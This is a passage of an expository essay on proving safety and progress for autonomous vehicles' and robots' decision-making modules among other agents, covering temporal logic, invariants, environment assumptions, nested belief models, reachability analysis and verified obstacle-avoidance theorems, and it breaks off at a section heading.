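# Proving Safety and Progress When Other Agents' Rationality Is Unbounded

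## What is being proved about a decision-making module, and against whom?

Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and programs that bid in auctions work among other agents that also make choices. Engineers usually build the software for such systems in layers. The perception layer uses sensor readings to estimate the system's position and surroundings, and low-level control turns a chosen manoeuvre into steering angles and brake pressure. The decision-making module sits between them and picks the manoeuvre, such as overtaking, yielding, turning left or waiting.

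People who build decision-making modules want to prove that the module never causes a stated kind of harm (safety) and that it gets where it is going (progress). In *Safe and Interpretable Autonomous Systems Design*, a doctoral thesis on autonomous vehicles, Cai (2021) writes that such proofs are extremely hard to formalise "because of unbounded rationality", which roughly means that nothing limits how the other agents on the road reason.

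More testing does not solve this problem. Processes that run side by side can interleave their steps in an enormous number of orders, which is why *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) says such programs cannot be tested exhaustively. The same is true of cars that react to one another, because their drivers' actions can also interleave in an enormous number of orders.

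A proof about the decision-making module usually assumes that the neighbouring layers, such as perception and braking, work correctly. A car with a proven module can therefore still hit a cyclist that its camera missed.

### A bridge with room for one car

A small example is enough to state the problem exactly. Cars A and B are at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. A runs the module whose behaviour someone wants to prove correct, and B is the other agent. In each round, both cars choose Go or Wait at the same time, and each sees the other's choice only afterwards.

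| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | Nobody moves, and a new round begins | B crosses in this round and leaves |
| **A goes** | A crosses in this round and leaves | Collision |

Once one car has left, the other has the bridge to itself. There are no horns, traffic lights or agreed rules about who goes first.

### Safety and progress

Lamport's 1977 paper also introduced the distinction between the two kinds of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property, which vehicle researchers tend to call progress, states that something must happen. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that he was generalising two older notions about programs meant to run once and stop: that the program never stops with a wrong answer, and that it does stop.

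Safety and progress are both properties of whole runs. A run is an infinite sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, in which each state follows from the one before by a single step. If the system stops, we treat its last state as repeating forever. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of runs, and a system has the property if every run it can produce is in that set. A module that collides in even one run out of a billion is therefore not safe in this sense. "The risk of collision is below one in a billion" is not a property of this kind, because a risk belongs to a whole collection of runs, not to a single run.

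Temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli brought into the field in 1977, has a sign for each idea. □P ("always P") means that P is true now and at every later moment. ◇P ("eventually P") means that P is true now or at some later moment. With ¬ for "not", the bridge has one safety property and two progress properties:

- □ ¬(A and B collide)
- ◇ (A has crossed)
- ◇ (B has crossed)

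The last two are separate demands. A proof may deliver the crossing of A and leave B stranded on the far bank.

A single crash is enough to refute a safety claim, but no finite log can refute a progress claim. Alpern and Schneider define P as a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite prefix that rules P out, whatever follows. They define P as a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies P. Suppose A and B have both waited for a thousand rounds. The property ◇(A has crossed) has still not been violated, since A may cross in round 1001.

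With a deadline, progress becomes a safety property: we know by the end of round ten whether "A crosses within ten rounds" holds. Passengers presumably care more about crossing by a deadline than about crossing eventually, but the version without a deadline is often easier to prove because it doesn't require counting steps.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "A waits until B has crossed, and B does cross" combines the safety property that A does not go before B has crossed with the liveness property that B eventually crosses. So a method for each kind covers, in principle, every property of single runs.

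### How the proofs go

To prove that something never happens, one looks for an invariant: a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true. Owicki and Lamport (1982), in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, set out the recipe. Let P be what is true at the start and Q what must always hold. Find a condition I such that

1. P implies I;
2. if I is true and the system takes any single step, I is still true;
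3. I implies Q.

Then Q holds throughout the run, by induction. The gain is that one checks single steps and never has to survey whole runs.

Their small example resembles the bridge example. Two processes share a resource that only one of them may use at a time, and each has a flag that the other can read. A process raises its own flag, then reads the other's, and uses the resource only if that flag is down. Q is "the two processes never use the resource at the same time".

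Q alone is too weak to serve as the invariant. It holds in a state where process 1 is inside with its flag down, but from there process 2 could raise its own flag, test flag 1, find it down and enter. The program never reaches that state, but a check of single steps from Q alone cannot exclude it. Owicki and Lamport therefore add a clause to Q for each process, stating that its flag is up once it has reached the point of testing the other's flag, or gone further. The stronger invariant rules out the violation. Process 2 enters only if flag 1 is down, and in that case process 1 has not yet reached its test, so it cannot be inside. The same argument works with the processes exchanged. Finding the extra clauses is the hard part, and Lamport conceded in 1977 that it took "considerable human ingenuity" even where a machine could do most of the checking.

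An invariant is not enough to prove that something eventually happens. Proving progress requires what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, which in its simplest form uses a measure that cannot keep falling forever. Each state is given a whole number V, zero or above, that equals zero only at the goal. If every step lowers V until it reaches zero, the system reaches the goal in at most as many steps as the starting value of V. For a robot alone in a corridor, ten squares from the door and moving one square toward it per step, V can be the number of squares left. A weaker condition is also enough, in which V never rises and always eventually falls again while it is above zero. The robot still arrives, but there is no bound on how long it takes.

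The argument can fail if there is a second robot in the corridor, because that robot can stand on the next square for ever and keep V at six. Progress proofs for several agents therefore tend to make assumptions about the others. In a longer example, Owicki and Lamport prove that one process always gets its turn, but only by explicitly assuming that the other process never stays inside for ever. They also assume fairness, which means that every process keeps getting chances to act. Safety proofs don't need this assumption, since a safety property that holds under fair scheduling also holds under unfair scheduling.

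Safety on its own is cheap. The flag program above is safe and nearly useless: if both processes raise their flags before either looks, each sees the other's flag and neither enters. Owicki and Lamport chose it knowing this, and remark that one could get the same safety property by "merely halting both processes". On the bridge, a car that waits in every round never collides, whatever the other car does. (On a motorway this is less comfortable, because somebody may run into a stationary car from behind. Whether standing still counts as safe depends on which bad event the engineers wrote down and on where the car stopped.)

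Robots can end up with this solution without anyone intending it. Cai lists the "robot-freezing problem" among the field's difficulties. In this problem, uncertainty about what the others will do spreads until the robot does not move at all. A safety theorem alone is therefore weak evidence that a module is good. The hard part is proving both that no collision ever occurs and that A eventually gets across.

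### Which other agents the proof covers

A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every history it may have observed. On the bridge, both cars are still there only if both have waited in every round so far, so until one leaves, the history is just the number of rounds played. A deterministic strategy therefore specifies the round in which the car first goes, or "never", and what the car does if the other has already left.

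Write σ for the module's strategy, τ for the strategies of all the other agents taken together, Ω for the set of strategies that the proof permits them, and φ for the property. The guarantee then has this form:

∃σ ∀τ ∈ Ω : the run of σ against τ satisfies φ.

In words, there is a strategy σ for the module such that the property holds for every permitted strategy τ of the others. The order of the quantifiers matters because engineers fix σ before the car leaves the factory, and the car then meets whatever τ is on the road. Swapping the quantifiers gives a much weaker statement, that for each τ some good σ exists, which helps only a designer who knows the neighbours' strategies in advance. Rock, paper, scissors satisfies only the weaker statement, since every hand can be beaten but no single hand beats them all. The strategy σ may still react to everything the others have done so far, but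 not to the choice they are making at this moment.

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, built a logic for statements of this kind, in which formulas range over the possible outcomes of games between a system and its environment. In the notation of *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, a typical formula puts the name of a group of agents in double angle brackets before "always" or "eventually". It means that the group can make a property hold always, or eventually, whatever the others do. Ågotnes and Goranko, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, explain the "always" case as saying that the agent can choose a strategy under which the property will always be true, "no matter what other agents do".

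That last phrase leaves Ω as large as it can be. An environment assumption, which is a stated condition on the other agents, makes it smaller. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) describes such an assumption as selecting the environment strategies that the agent considers possible. The module no longer has to cope with the strategies that the assumption excludes, so more becomes provable, but the proof gives no protection against them. If Ω leaves out drivers who run red lights, the theorem covers no run with such a driver in it. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) makes the same point about systems that a computer constructs from a specification, which meet their guarantee for all behaviour that satisfies the assumption but give no guarantee where the others violate it.

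Shrinking Ω too far makes the theorem worthless. If Ω is empty, there is no τ left to test, so every strategy achieves every goal. A subtler mistake is to use an assumption that the module can break by itself. Suppose the theorem is "if no car on this road ever brakes hard, there is no collision". The module can make the assumption false by braking hard, and the theorem then holds even if cars collide behind it. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) rules this out by requiring that the environment can keep the assumption true whatever the system does. The weakest assumption that is still strong enough would be best, but the same paper shows that there may be no single weakest one.

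Many designs never state Ω. In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) argue that work on a single vehicle's strategy typically does not define how the other agents are assumed to behave, and that this prevents complete safety guarantees. Engineers call a written pairing of the assumption and the guarantee an assume-guarantee contract.

### Unbounded and bounded rationality

"Unbounded rationality" is a description of what Ω contains, and an ambiguous one, because it can refer to two quite different agents.

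One kind of agent is the perfect optimiser, which always takes the action that best serves its goals and can reason without limit, including about what everyone else is thinking. This is a strong assumption because it removes from Ω every strategy that would be a mistake given the optimiser's own goals.

The other is the unmodelled agent, whose reasoning the proof does not describe. It may be brilliant, confused, malicious or inactive, and Ω contains everything it could physically do. A guarantee against the unmodelled agent also holds against the perfect optimiser, since the optimiser's strategies are among the physically possible ones, but a guarantee against the optimiser need not hold against the unmodelled agent.

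Bounded rationality means reasoning within a limit that we can state. The limit may be on depth (agent B considers what agent A will do, but not what A expects B to do), memory (B recalls only the last three rounds), computation (B must decide within a tenth of a second) or accuracy (B usually picks its best action but sometimes picks a worse one).

The difference remains after A has crossed the bridge and left. If B is a perfect optimiser that wants to get home, it crosses at once, so ◇(B has crossed) holds. If B is unmodelled, it may wait at the empty bridge forever, and no strategy of A's can prevent this.

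## Why does the rationality of other agents stand in the way?

Cai lists four difficulties in designing a decision-making module. First, often no available action satisfies every rule, so the designer has to rank actions that each break a different one. Second, uncertainty about the other agents can freeze the robot. Third, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Fourth, proofs are hard to formalise "because of unbounded rationality".

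Cai does not define that phrase or argue the point there. On a June 2021 conference poster, Cai and colleagues list unbounded rationality and robot freezing as a single item, and add that other agents can deliberately make safety impossible. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version of *Rules of the Road*, they attribute the difficulty to having to reason about other agents' complex behaviours.

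The rationality of other agents stands in the way because we usually don't know what they want or what they expect everyone else to do. If we did, unbounded rationality would help the prover, since an agent that always takes its best action should be easier to predict than one that blunders. The economist Herbert Simon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, wanted to replace this perfectly rational "economic man" with agents that have realistic information and computing power.

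### Any behaviour is optimal for some goal

Whether an action by car B is a mistake depends on B's goals, so we need to know those goals before we can use perfect rationality to remove B's mistakes from Ω. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a rule for what to do in each state. An observer sees at most the policy p(R) = π and has to infer R from it.

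For any policy π, define a reward function R_π that gives a reward of 1 for the action π takes in each state and 0 for every other action. An agent that follows π receives 1 at every step, and no agent can do better, so π is optimal for R_π. For example, even if B waits for two rounds and then drives onto the bridge in round three, whatever A does, its strategy is optimal for some reward function. Assuming that B is perfectly rational, without assuming anything about its goals, therefore removes no strategy from Ω.

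R_π is contrived, and one might reply that simpler explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann examine this reply, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. They argue that contrived pairs are among the simplest of all, because a few extra lines of code build them from the policy itself. Another rival comes from reversing both parts. A driver who wants to avoid collisions and plans well behaves exactly like a driver who wants collisions and always picks the worst way to get them, and the two descriptions are about equally long. Choosing between them takes what the paper calls a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot supply. (These simplicity results are only semi-formal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.)

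I think this is a smaller problem for a safety proof than it first appears. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the whole policy, and anyone who knows what B will do at every bridge can avoid B without knowing why B does it. B's goals matter to the proof because we might use them to predict what B will do where nobody has watched it, and even an approximate answer may be enough for that.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function used to compute an optimal policy only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true reward function. On the bridge, it would be enough if driving into A were a mistake under every goal B might have.

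Cai makes this kind of assumption by supposing that other agents may rank their rules in many different ways, but all rank safety highest. This assumption excludes drivers who want to crash, and observing traffic cannot prove it.

Even fully known goals do not settle what the others will do. In one of Cai's examples, car Y finds debris in its lane and can either stay where it is or break the law to pass. Car X is coming the other way and can keep its speed or accelerate. Both rank avoiding a collision first, and each knows the other's ranking. The scores, with X's first, are:

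| | Y stays | Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| **X keeps its speed** | 6, 3 | 6, 6 |
| **X accelerates** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

If car X expects car Y to stay, X should accelerate. If Y expects X to keep its speed, Y should pass. If both act on these expectations at once, they collide, even though each did the best thing given what it expected.

### What A does depends on what B expects A to do

To predict B, then, A needs to know B's expectations, which are partly about A. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) models agents in this position. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one agent that cannot see the full state of the world. The agent holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over the set S of possible states. It updates the belief after each observation and picks the action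 with the highest expected long-run reward. In a POMDP, other agents appear only as noise in how the world changes, so the agent cannot learn about them from repeated meetings.

In an interactive POMDP, agent i has beliefs about the world and about agent j together. The set of states becomes

IS_i = S × M_j,

where M_j is the set of possible models of j. Some of these models are crude, such as "j picks every action with equal probability". Others treat j as a rational agent with preferences and a belief of its own. That belief is a distribution over S × M_i, and M_i contains models of i, which contain beliefs about j, and so on without end.

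Suppose agent A sees agent B edge forward. A has to work out what B has just seen, how that changed B's opinion of A, and how B expects A to interpret the move. To plan, A must also simulate how its own next move will change B's beliefs, as *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) points out. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi find that when these beliefs about beliefs are nested infinitely, the optimal actions are only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can approach the answer but in general never finishes.

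They cut the nesting at a finite depth and build upwards. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other agent as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent, and so on up to level l. If there are at most M models at each level, solving the level-l agent's problem requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs, each of which is already hard to solve.

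The bridge example shows what the cut assumes. Suppose that, in a single round, crossing is worth 1, waiting 0 and a collision −100. Going is then worthwhile only if the probability that the other car goes is below 1 in 101. Each driver expects an opponent exactly one level below their own.

| Driver's level | If level 0 tosses a coin | If level 0 always waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait | Go |
| 2 | Go | Wait |
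| 3 | Wait | Go |
| 4 | Go | Wait |

If the lowest-level agent decides by tossing a coin, a level-2 car and a level-4 car both go, and they collide. Each reasoned correctly, but from a wrong model of the other. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that an agent with a finite level may fail to predict a more sophisticated one.

Changing the assumption about the level-0 driver reverses the prediction at every higher level. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) generalises this observation. An action is rationalisable if it is a best reply to some belief about the others, in which they also choose best replies to their beliefs, and so on. Every rationalisable action is a level-1 choice under some assumption about level 0. Going and waiting are both rationalisable on the bridge, so the prediction depends largely on what the modeller assumes about level 0.

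A result in game theory suggests that cutting off agents' reasoning about each other can do harm even when the cut is deep, although few drivers wonder what the other driver thinks they think forty levels down. Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* illustrates the result with the economist Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game. Two players each decide whether to attack. A joint attack gives each player a payoff of θ, attacking alone gives θ − 1, and not attacking gives 0. If everyone knows that θ is 2/5, each player should attack if and only if the other does.

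Now suppose θ is equally likely to be 2/5 or −2/5, and only player 1 sees which. If it is 2/5, the players' computers automatically send confirmations back and forth, and each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The argument then climbs one message at a time:

1. If player 2 has received nothing, the probability that θ is −2/5 is two-thirds. Player 1 would not attack in that case, so player 2 stays put.
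2. If player 1 has sent a message and received no reply, the message probably never arrived. Player 2 is therefore probably staying put, so player 1 stays put.
3. The same reasoning applies after every further message, so nobody attacks, however many messages get through.

If we replace −2/5 with 6/5, a value at which attacking is better whatever the other player does, everybody attacks, by the same induction. In either version, a player who has sent or received forty messages knows that θ is 2/5, knows that the other player knows it, and so on through forty levels. The player's knowledge of θ through those forty levels is the same in both versions, but the player attacks only in the version with 6/5.

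Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this holds generally. For any rationalisable action and any depth k, there is a situation with almost the same first k levels of belief in which that action is the only rationalisable one. The theorem requires that each action could be the best one regardless of what the others do. This is plausible on a road, where a driver fleeing the police might go whatever A does, and a driver eating lunch might wait whatever A does.

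*Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) shows that sharper predictions can survive small changes in beliefs once we stop assuming that all players can reason without limit. So for predictions that depend on what agents believe about one another, Cai is right in a fairly literal sense that the trouble arises "because of unbounded rationality."

Driving researchers often stop the regress differently, by making one car the leader and the other the follower. The autonomous car picks a plan, and the human driver responds to it as if it were fixed. According to *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), this assumes that the human responds optimally and that the car knows what the human is optimising. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) adds that the human must observe or exactly predict the car's future path, which is hardly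 realistic except over very short times. This approach fails on the bridge because both cars choose at the same moment. Researchers are still looking for a better treatment, and *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes combining leading predictors and planners in a single game as a gap in the field.

### Joint choices multiply

Ten cars with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions in a single step, and 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, joint sequences over two steps. Cai and colleagues object that game-theoretic planners often define rewards on these joint actions and so become unmanageable as cars are added.

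Rationality does not cause this growth, since ten cars that chose at random would have just as many joint actions. Not every proof has to check every joint action. If each car's movement depends only on its own action, then whether A collides with another car depends only on those two cars. We can therefore check that A hits nobody in the next step by taking the nine other cars one at a time, which means checking 9 × 25 = 225 pairs of actions.

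The shortcut fails when the proof relies on predicting what the others will choose. Whether B yields to A may depend on whether C is close behind B, and C's choice may depend on D, so the proof has to consider the cars together. In an interactive POMDP, A's belief also has to cover the combinations of the other cars' models. With ten candidate models for each of nine other cars, there are a billion combinations for every physical state. This is a bigger problem for proving progress than for proving safety, because A gets through a crowded junction only if the others clear it in some workable order.

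### Is a guarantee without assumptions "ill-posed"?

Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019) argue in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* that, because agents' choices depend on one another, the problem of giving guarantees for a single agent is "ill-posed" without an assumption about how the others behave. Cai's thesis repeats the sentence. The paper proposes an assume-guarantee contract as the remedy.

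Strictly speaking, the problem is well-posed even with no assumption about the other agents. Ω then contains everything they could physically do, and whether some strategy σ achieves the property has a definite answer. For "A never collides on the bridge" the answer is yes, because A can wait forever. For a car boxed in on a motorway by drivers determined to hit it, the answer is no. The problem is ill-posed if the designer leaves Ω unstated, because then nobody can tell which drivers "safe" covers.

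Writing an assumption down is not always enough either. Cai gives a sample contract that assumes other agents will "often" follow traffic laws. A proof cannot use this assumption to rule out any strategy in Ω, because a driver who has stopped at a thousand red lights may run the next one and still have obeyed the law often.

The claim is also too strong if it means that a proof needs assumptions about how other agents decide. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives a distance that a robot must keep from a moving obstacle so that the two never collide while the robot is moving, a property called passive safety. The condition uses only the obstacle's position and top speed. A top speed is still an assumption about behaviour, but it holds or fails regardless of what the obstacle wants or expects the robot to do. The guarantee is correspondingly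 modest, since the obstacle may still run into the robot once the robot has stopped, and keeping the distance does not by itself get the robot to its destination.

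## What can be proved if the others may do anything?

A standard way to check a guarantee against unmodelled agents is to treat the problem as a game. One imaginary opponent controls all the other agents and tries to make the property fail. Real agents may have no such aim, but if the module can win this game, the property also holds against them, however well or badly they reason, because the opponent could have chosen the same actions.

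A cautious player uses what game theorists call a maximin strategy, the one whose worst possible payoff is highest. In a single round on the bridge, with the same payoffs as before, A's worst payoff is −100 if it goes and 0 if it waits, so the maximin strategy is to wait. Choosing at random doesn't improve on this, because if A goes with probability p, its expected payoff in the worst case is −100p, which is highest when p is zero.

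### Working backwards from a collision

A crash can become unavoidable well before a car hits anything, so a designer needs to know every state from which the opponent can force harm. The designer computes this set backwards, starting with the states that are already harmful. Each step adds every state in which the opponent can answer each of the module's actions with a move into the set, until there are none left to add. From any state outside the final set, the module has an action that keeps the state outside whatever the opponent does, so "the state is outside the set" can serve as an invariant.

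Suppose A is still driving towards the bridge along a road divided into squares. In each step, A changes its speed by at most 1, up to a top speed of 3, and then moves a number of squares equal to its new speed. B may drive onto the bridge at any moment and stop there, so in the worst case the bridge entrance is blocked. Let d be the number of squares A must move to be on the bridge.

- The first pass finds that A is lost at speed 2 if d is 1, and at speed 3 if d is 1 or 2, because even hard braking carries it onto the bridge in this step.
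- The second pass adds speed 3 with d equal to 3. Braking to speed 2 leaves A one square away, which the first pass has already marked as lost.
- The third pass adds nothing.

A is therefore safe at speeds 1, 2 and 3 if d is at least 1, 2 and 4 respectively.

For continuous motion, engineers call this Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. It produces a number V(x) for each state x, which *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes as showing whether the robot is "doomed" to fail despite its best efforts. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the step-by-step version. Let g(x) be a safety margin that is negative exactly when x is a collision, and let f(x, a, b) be the next state if the robot does a and the opponent does b. Then

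V(x) = min{ g(x), maxₐ min_b V(f(x, a, b)) }.

V(x) is the smallest margin the robot ever has when it starts from x, if it plays as well as possible and the opponent plays as harmfully as possible. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest set in which the robot can stay safe forever. Because the opponent picks b after the robot has picked a, the guarantee holds even against an opponent that always guesses the robot's move correctly.

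The exact method works on a grid of states, which Hu notes is intractable when a state has many variables. One of Hu's examples has 18 variables, so even with only ten grid values for each, the table would have 10¹⁸ entries. Engineers therefore often train a neural network to approximate V, but the approximation lacks the exact V's guarantee.

### Solving the bridge

A can guarantee only one of the three properties we want on the bridge, that there is no collision, and it can do so only by waiting until B has left. If A's strategy is to wait for n − 1 rounds and then go, an opponent that does the same will hit it.

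The same opponent shows that A cannot guarantee its own crossing, even if we drop the demand for safety. For every strategy that goes first in some round, there is an opponent that goes in that round too, and if A waits for B, A never crosses when B never moves. As we saw earlier, A cannot make B cross either.

A can do much better if it gives up certainty. Suppose that in each round A goes with probability p, and that B cannot predict A's random choice. If B plans to go in round n, they collide only if A waits n − 1 times and then goes, which has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, at most p. Otherwise A gets across, either before round n or after B has left. If B never goes, A crosses with probability 1. So A crosses with probability at least 1 − p, whatever B does.

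This makes A wait a long time, a million rounds on average if p is one in a million and B never moves. It also doesn't prove safety in the sense used so far, because some runs end in a collision.

Only B waiting forever blocks a proof of progress. If we remove that behaviour from Ω, "wait until B has left, then go" guarantees all three properties. But two cars that both follow this strategy will wait for each other forever.

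### Machine-checked proofs for ground robots

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal, Vogelbacher and Platzer apply this style of argument to robots that drive along curves among moving obstacles. Their model is a loop in which an obstacle first picks any direction and any speed up to a known maximum V. The robot then brakes as hard as it can, stays put if it has already stopped, or accelerates along a new curve if a distance test allows it. Both then move for at most ε seconds, the robot's longest reaction time. In a refined version, the obstacle may change its speed and direction any number of times between the robot's decisions.

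The team checked the proofs with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix a computer's decisions with continuous motion. They supplied the invariants by hand, and the program did 85% of the proof steps automatically. The speeds, braking rates and reaction times are symbols in the proofs, so each theorem covers all their values.

The model needs the obstacle's top speed, because an obstacle with no speed limit could cross any gap before the robot reacted. Mitsch and colleagues prove four kinds of safety, which assume different things about obstacles:

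| Kind of safety | What the robot guarantees | What the proof assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static | It never touches an obstacle | They never move |
| Passive | It never touches an obstacle while it is moving | They have a known top speed |
| Passive friendly | Passive safety, and when it stops, obstacles still have room to stop too | They have a known top speed, a known minimum braking power and a known longest reaction time |
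| Passive orientation | It touches nothing while moving, except an obstacle that came from outside its field of view while it stayed inside the area it had seen | They have a known top speed |

Let d be the distance to the nearest obstacle, v the robot's speed, b its braking rate and A its greatest acceleration. The robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if

- for static safety, d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv);
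- for passive safety, d > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

Static safety requires about 1.31 m for a robot that moves at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at up to 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the robot has just begun to accelerate when it needs to stop. It covers 0.205 m and reaches 2.1 m/s during the reaction time, then needs another 1.1025 m to brake to a halt.

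All this takes 1.15 seconds. An obstacle that heads straight for the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 1.725 m in that time, so passive safety requires about 3.03 m. Although the obstacle is slower than the robot, allowing for its movement more than doubles the required distance.

The proof of passive safety uses the invariant that d > v²/2b + Vv/b while the robot is moving. Each of the robot's three options preserves this invariant. If the robot brakes, the gap shrinks at a rate of at most v + V, while the required distance shrinks at exactly v + V. If the robot stands still, the condition does not apply. If it accelerates, it has already passed the distance test, which guarantees that the invariant will still hold ε seconds later.

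The required distance must also cover the worst case of any uncertainty about the robot itself. An error of up to 20 cm in the robot's estimate of its position adds 20 cm. If the floor may be slippery enough to halve the braking power, the distance rises from 3.03 m to 5.71 m, because the robot has to allow for good grip while it accelerates and poor grip when it brakes.

Passive safety still lets a robot stop where an obstacle can no longer avoid it. Passive friendly safety rules this out by adding the obstacle's stopping distance. If obstacles take up to half a second to react and can brake at 2 m/s², the robot in the example needs about 4.35 m. The theorem then shows that the obstacle can stop in time. If it fails to do so, Mitsch and colleagues blame the obstacle and still count the robot as safe. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for cars, also defines safety partly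 by blame.

Under passive orientation safety, a robot must be able to stop within the area it could see when it chose its curve, and anything approaching from outside that area is responsible for avoiding the robot. The definition is meant for places such as roads with lanes, where a robot that had to stop for everything close behind it would hardly move.

If every moving thing is passively safe, there are no collisions at all.

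### Can the robot reach its goal, or will it?

Proofs of progress need stronger assumptions. Mitsch and colleagues point out that an unrestricted obstacle can block the robot's path, wait for it to plan another, and then block that one too.

Their first progress theorem avoids the difficulty by leaving obstacles out. A robot drives along a straight lane to a waypoint, and the theorem guarantees that at least one run of the model enters the goal region and that no run overshoots it. The goal region must be long enough for the robot to stop inside it, which means longer than 35 cm at an approach speed of 1 m/s with the braking rate and reaction time used above.

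In the second theorem, the robot has to get past a junction while an obstacle drives across its path. The obstacle must stay above a minimum speed, so it cannot park on the junction. Again, the theorem guarantees only that at least one run of the model gets the robot across, not that every run does.

This guarantee is also weaker than it appears. A run includes the obstacle's choices as well as the robot's, so the formula is true if some combination of the two gets the robot across. In the earlier notation, it has the form ∃σ ∃τ, whereas a guarantee against arbitrary behaviour needs ∃σ ∀τ.

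Mitsch and colleagues then add deadlines, and the formulas in these theorems cover every run. They also make the robot's controller stricter, so that it accelerates whenever the way is clear and cannot stand still for no reason. Suppose the obstacle is 10 m short of the junction and never drops below 0.5 m/s, and the robot is waiting 8 m away. The obstacle may take up to 20 seconds to reach the junction. The robot then needs up to 0.1 seconds to notice that the way is clear and 4 seconds to drive 8 m at full acceleration, so any deadline beyond 24.1 seconds is long enough. As the obstacle's minimum speed falls towards zero, the deadline grows without limit, and at zero the situation is the same as on the bridge when B never moves.

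Mitsch and colleagues think it is often enough in practice to prove safety and only test progress. This seems right for a robot in a quiet corridor but more doubtful for one in a crowd.

### The freezing robot problem

Worst-case distances are hard to keep among people. Under the passive safety formula, if the nearest person is half a metre away, the robot in the example may accelerate only when it is moving slower than about 0.28 m/s. If someone is within 23 cm, it must not start moving.

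Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call the extreme case the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem. If so, spreading uncertainty is not the whole cause, contrary to what Cai's account suggests. Suppose several people are walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, and the planner knows each person's path exactly. The paths leave no gap, so the planner finds no way through. Real pedestrians would usually move apart to let the robot pass, but the planner treats their paths as fixed. Trying to keep clear of everyone can itself be dangerous. In one run in a cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to make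 way for people.

Trautman proposes that the robot should expect cooperation. His method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a probability distribution over the whole future path of each person and of the robot. It then multiplies these distributions by a factor that is small for any combination of paths in which the robot and a person come too close. In the combinations that remain likely, both sides make room, and the robot follows its own part of the most likely one. An extended version also allows for several possible destinations for each person.

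Trautman and colleagues tested this in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours (*Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, 2015). In 488 runs, they compared the cooperative planners with a planner that did not expect cooperation, a simpler reactive planner and people steering the robot by remote control. The extended cooperative planner did about as well as the human operators at densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre. The non-cooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended planner and twice as often as the basic cooperative one. The reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. It used the dynamic window approach, the basis of the controllers that Mitsch and colleagues verified, but the robot did not run their verified version.

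I think this is good evidence that robots in crowds should expect people to make way. It is not evidence against the worst-case theorems, because a planner that predicts people's paths and swerves around them is different from one that always keeps enough distance to stop.

But expecting cooperation changes the guarantee. The robot no longer allows for everyone in Ω, because it assigns a low probability to people refusing to make way, and it may drive into a gap that only opens if they move. On the bridge, two cars collide if each expects the other to give way. "Unsafe a third as often" is a frequency measured in one dining hall, and it doesn't guarantee safety with the next person.

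*Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) shows how much a planner's safety can depend on the expectation that people will give way. A cooperative planner had no collisions among simulated pedestrians but was unsafe in 17% of runs when Trautman and Patel tested it on recordings of real crowds. The unsafe rate on the recordings was the same for a planner trained by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, whose developers had also observed no collisions in simulation. Trautman and Patel attribute the difference to "overly flexible" simulated people, who give way too easily. Recordings probably err in the opposite direction, because the robot wasn't there when they were made and the people in them can't react to it.

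### Making worst-case safety less cautious

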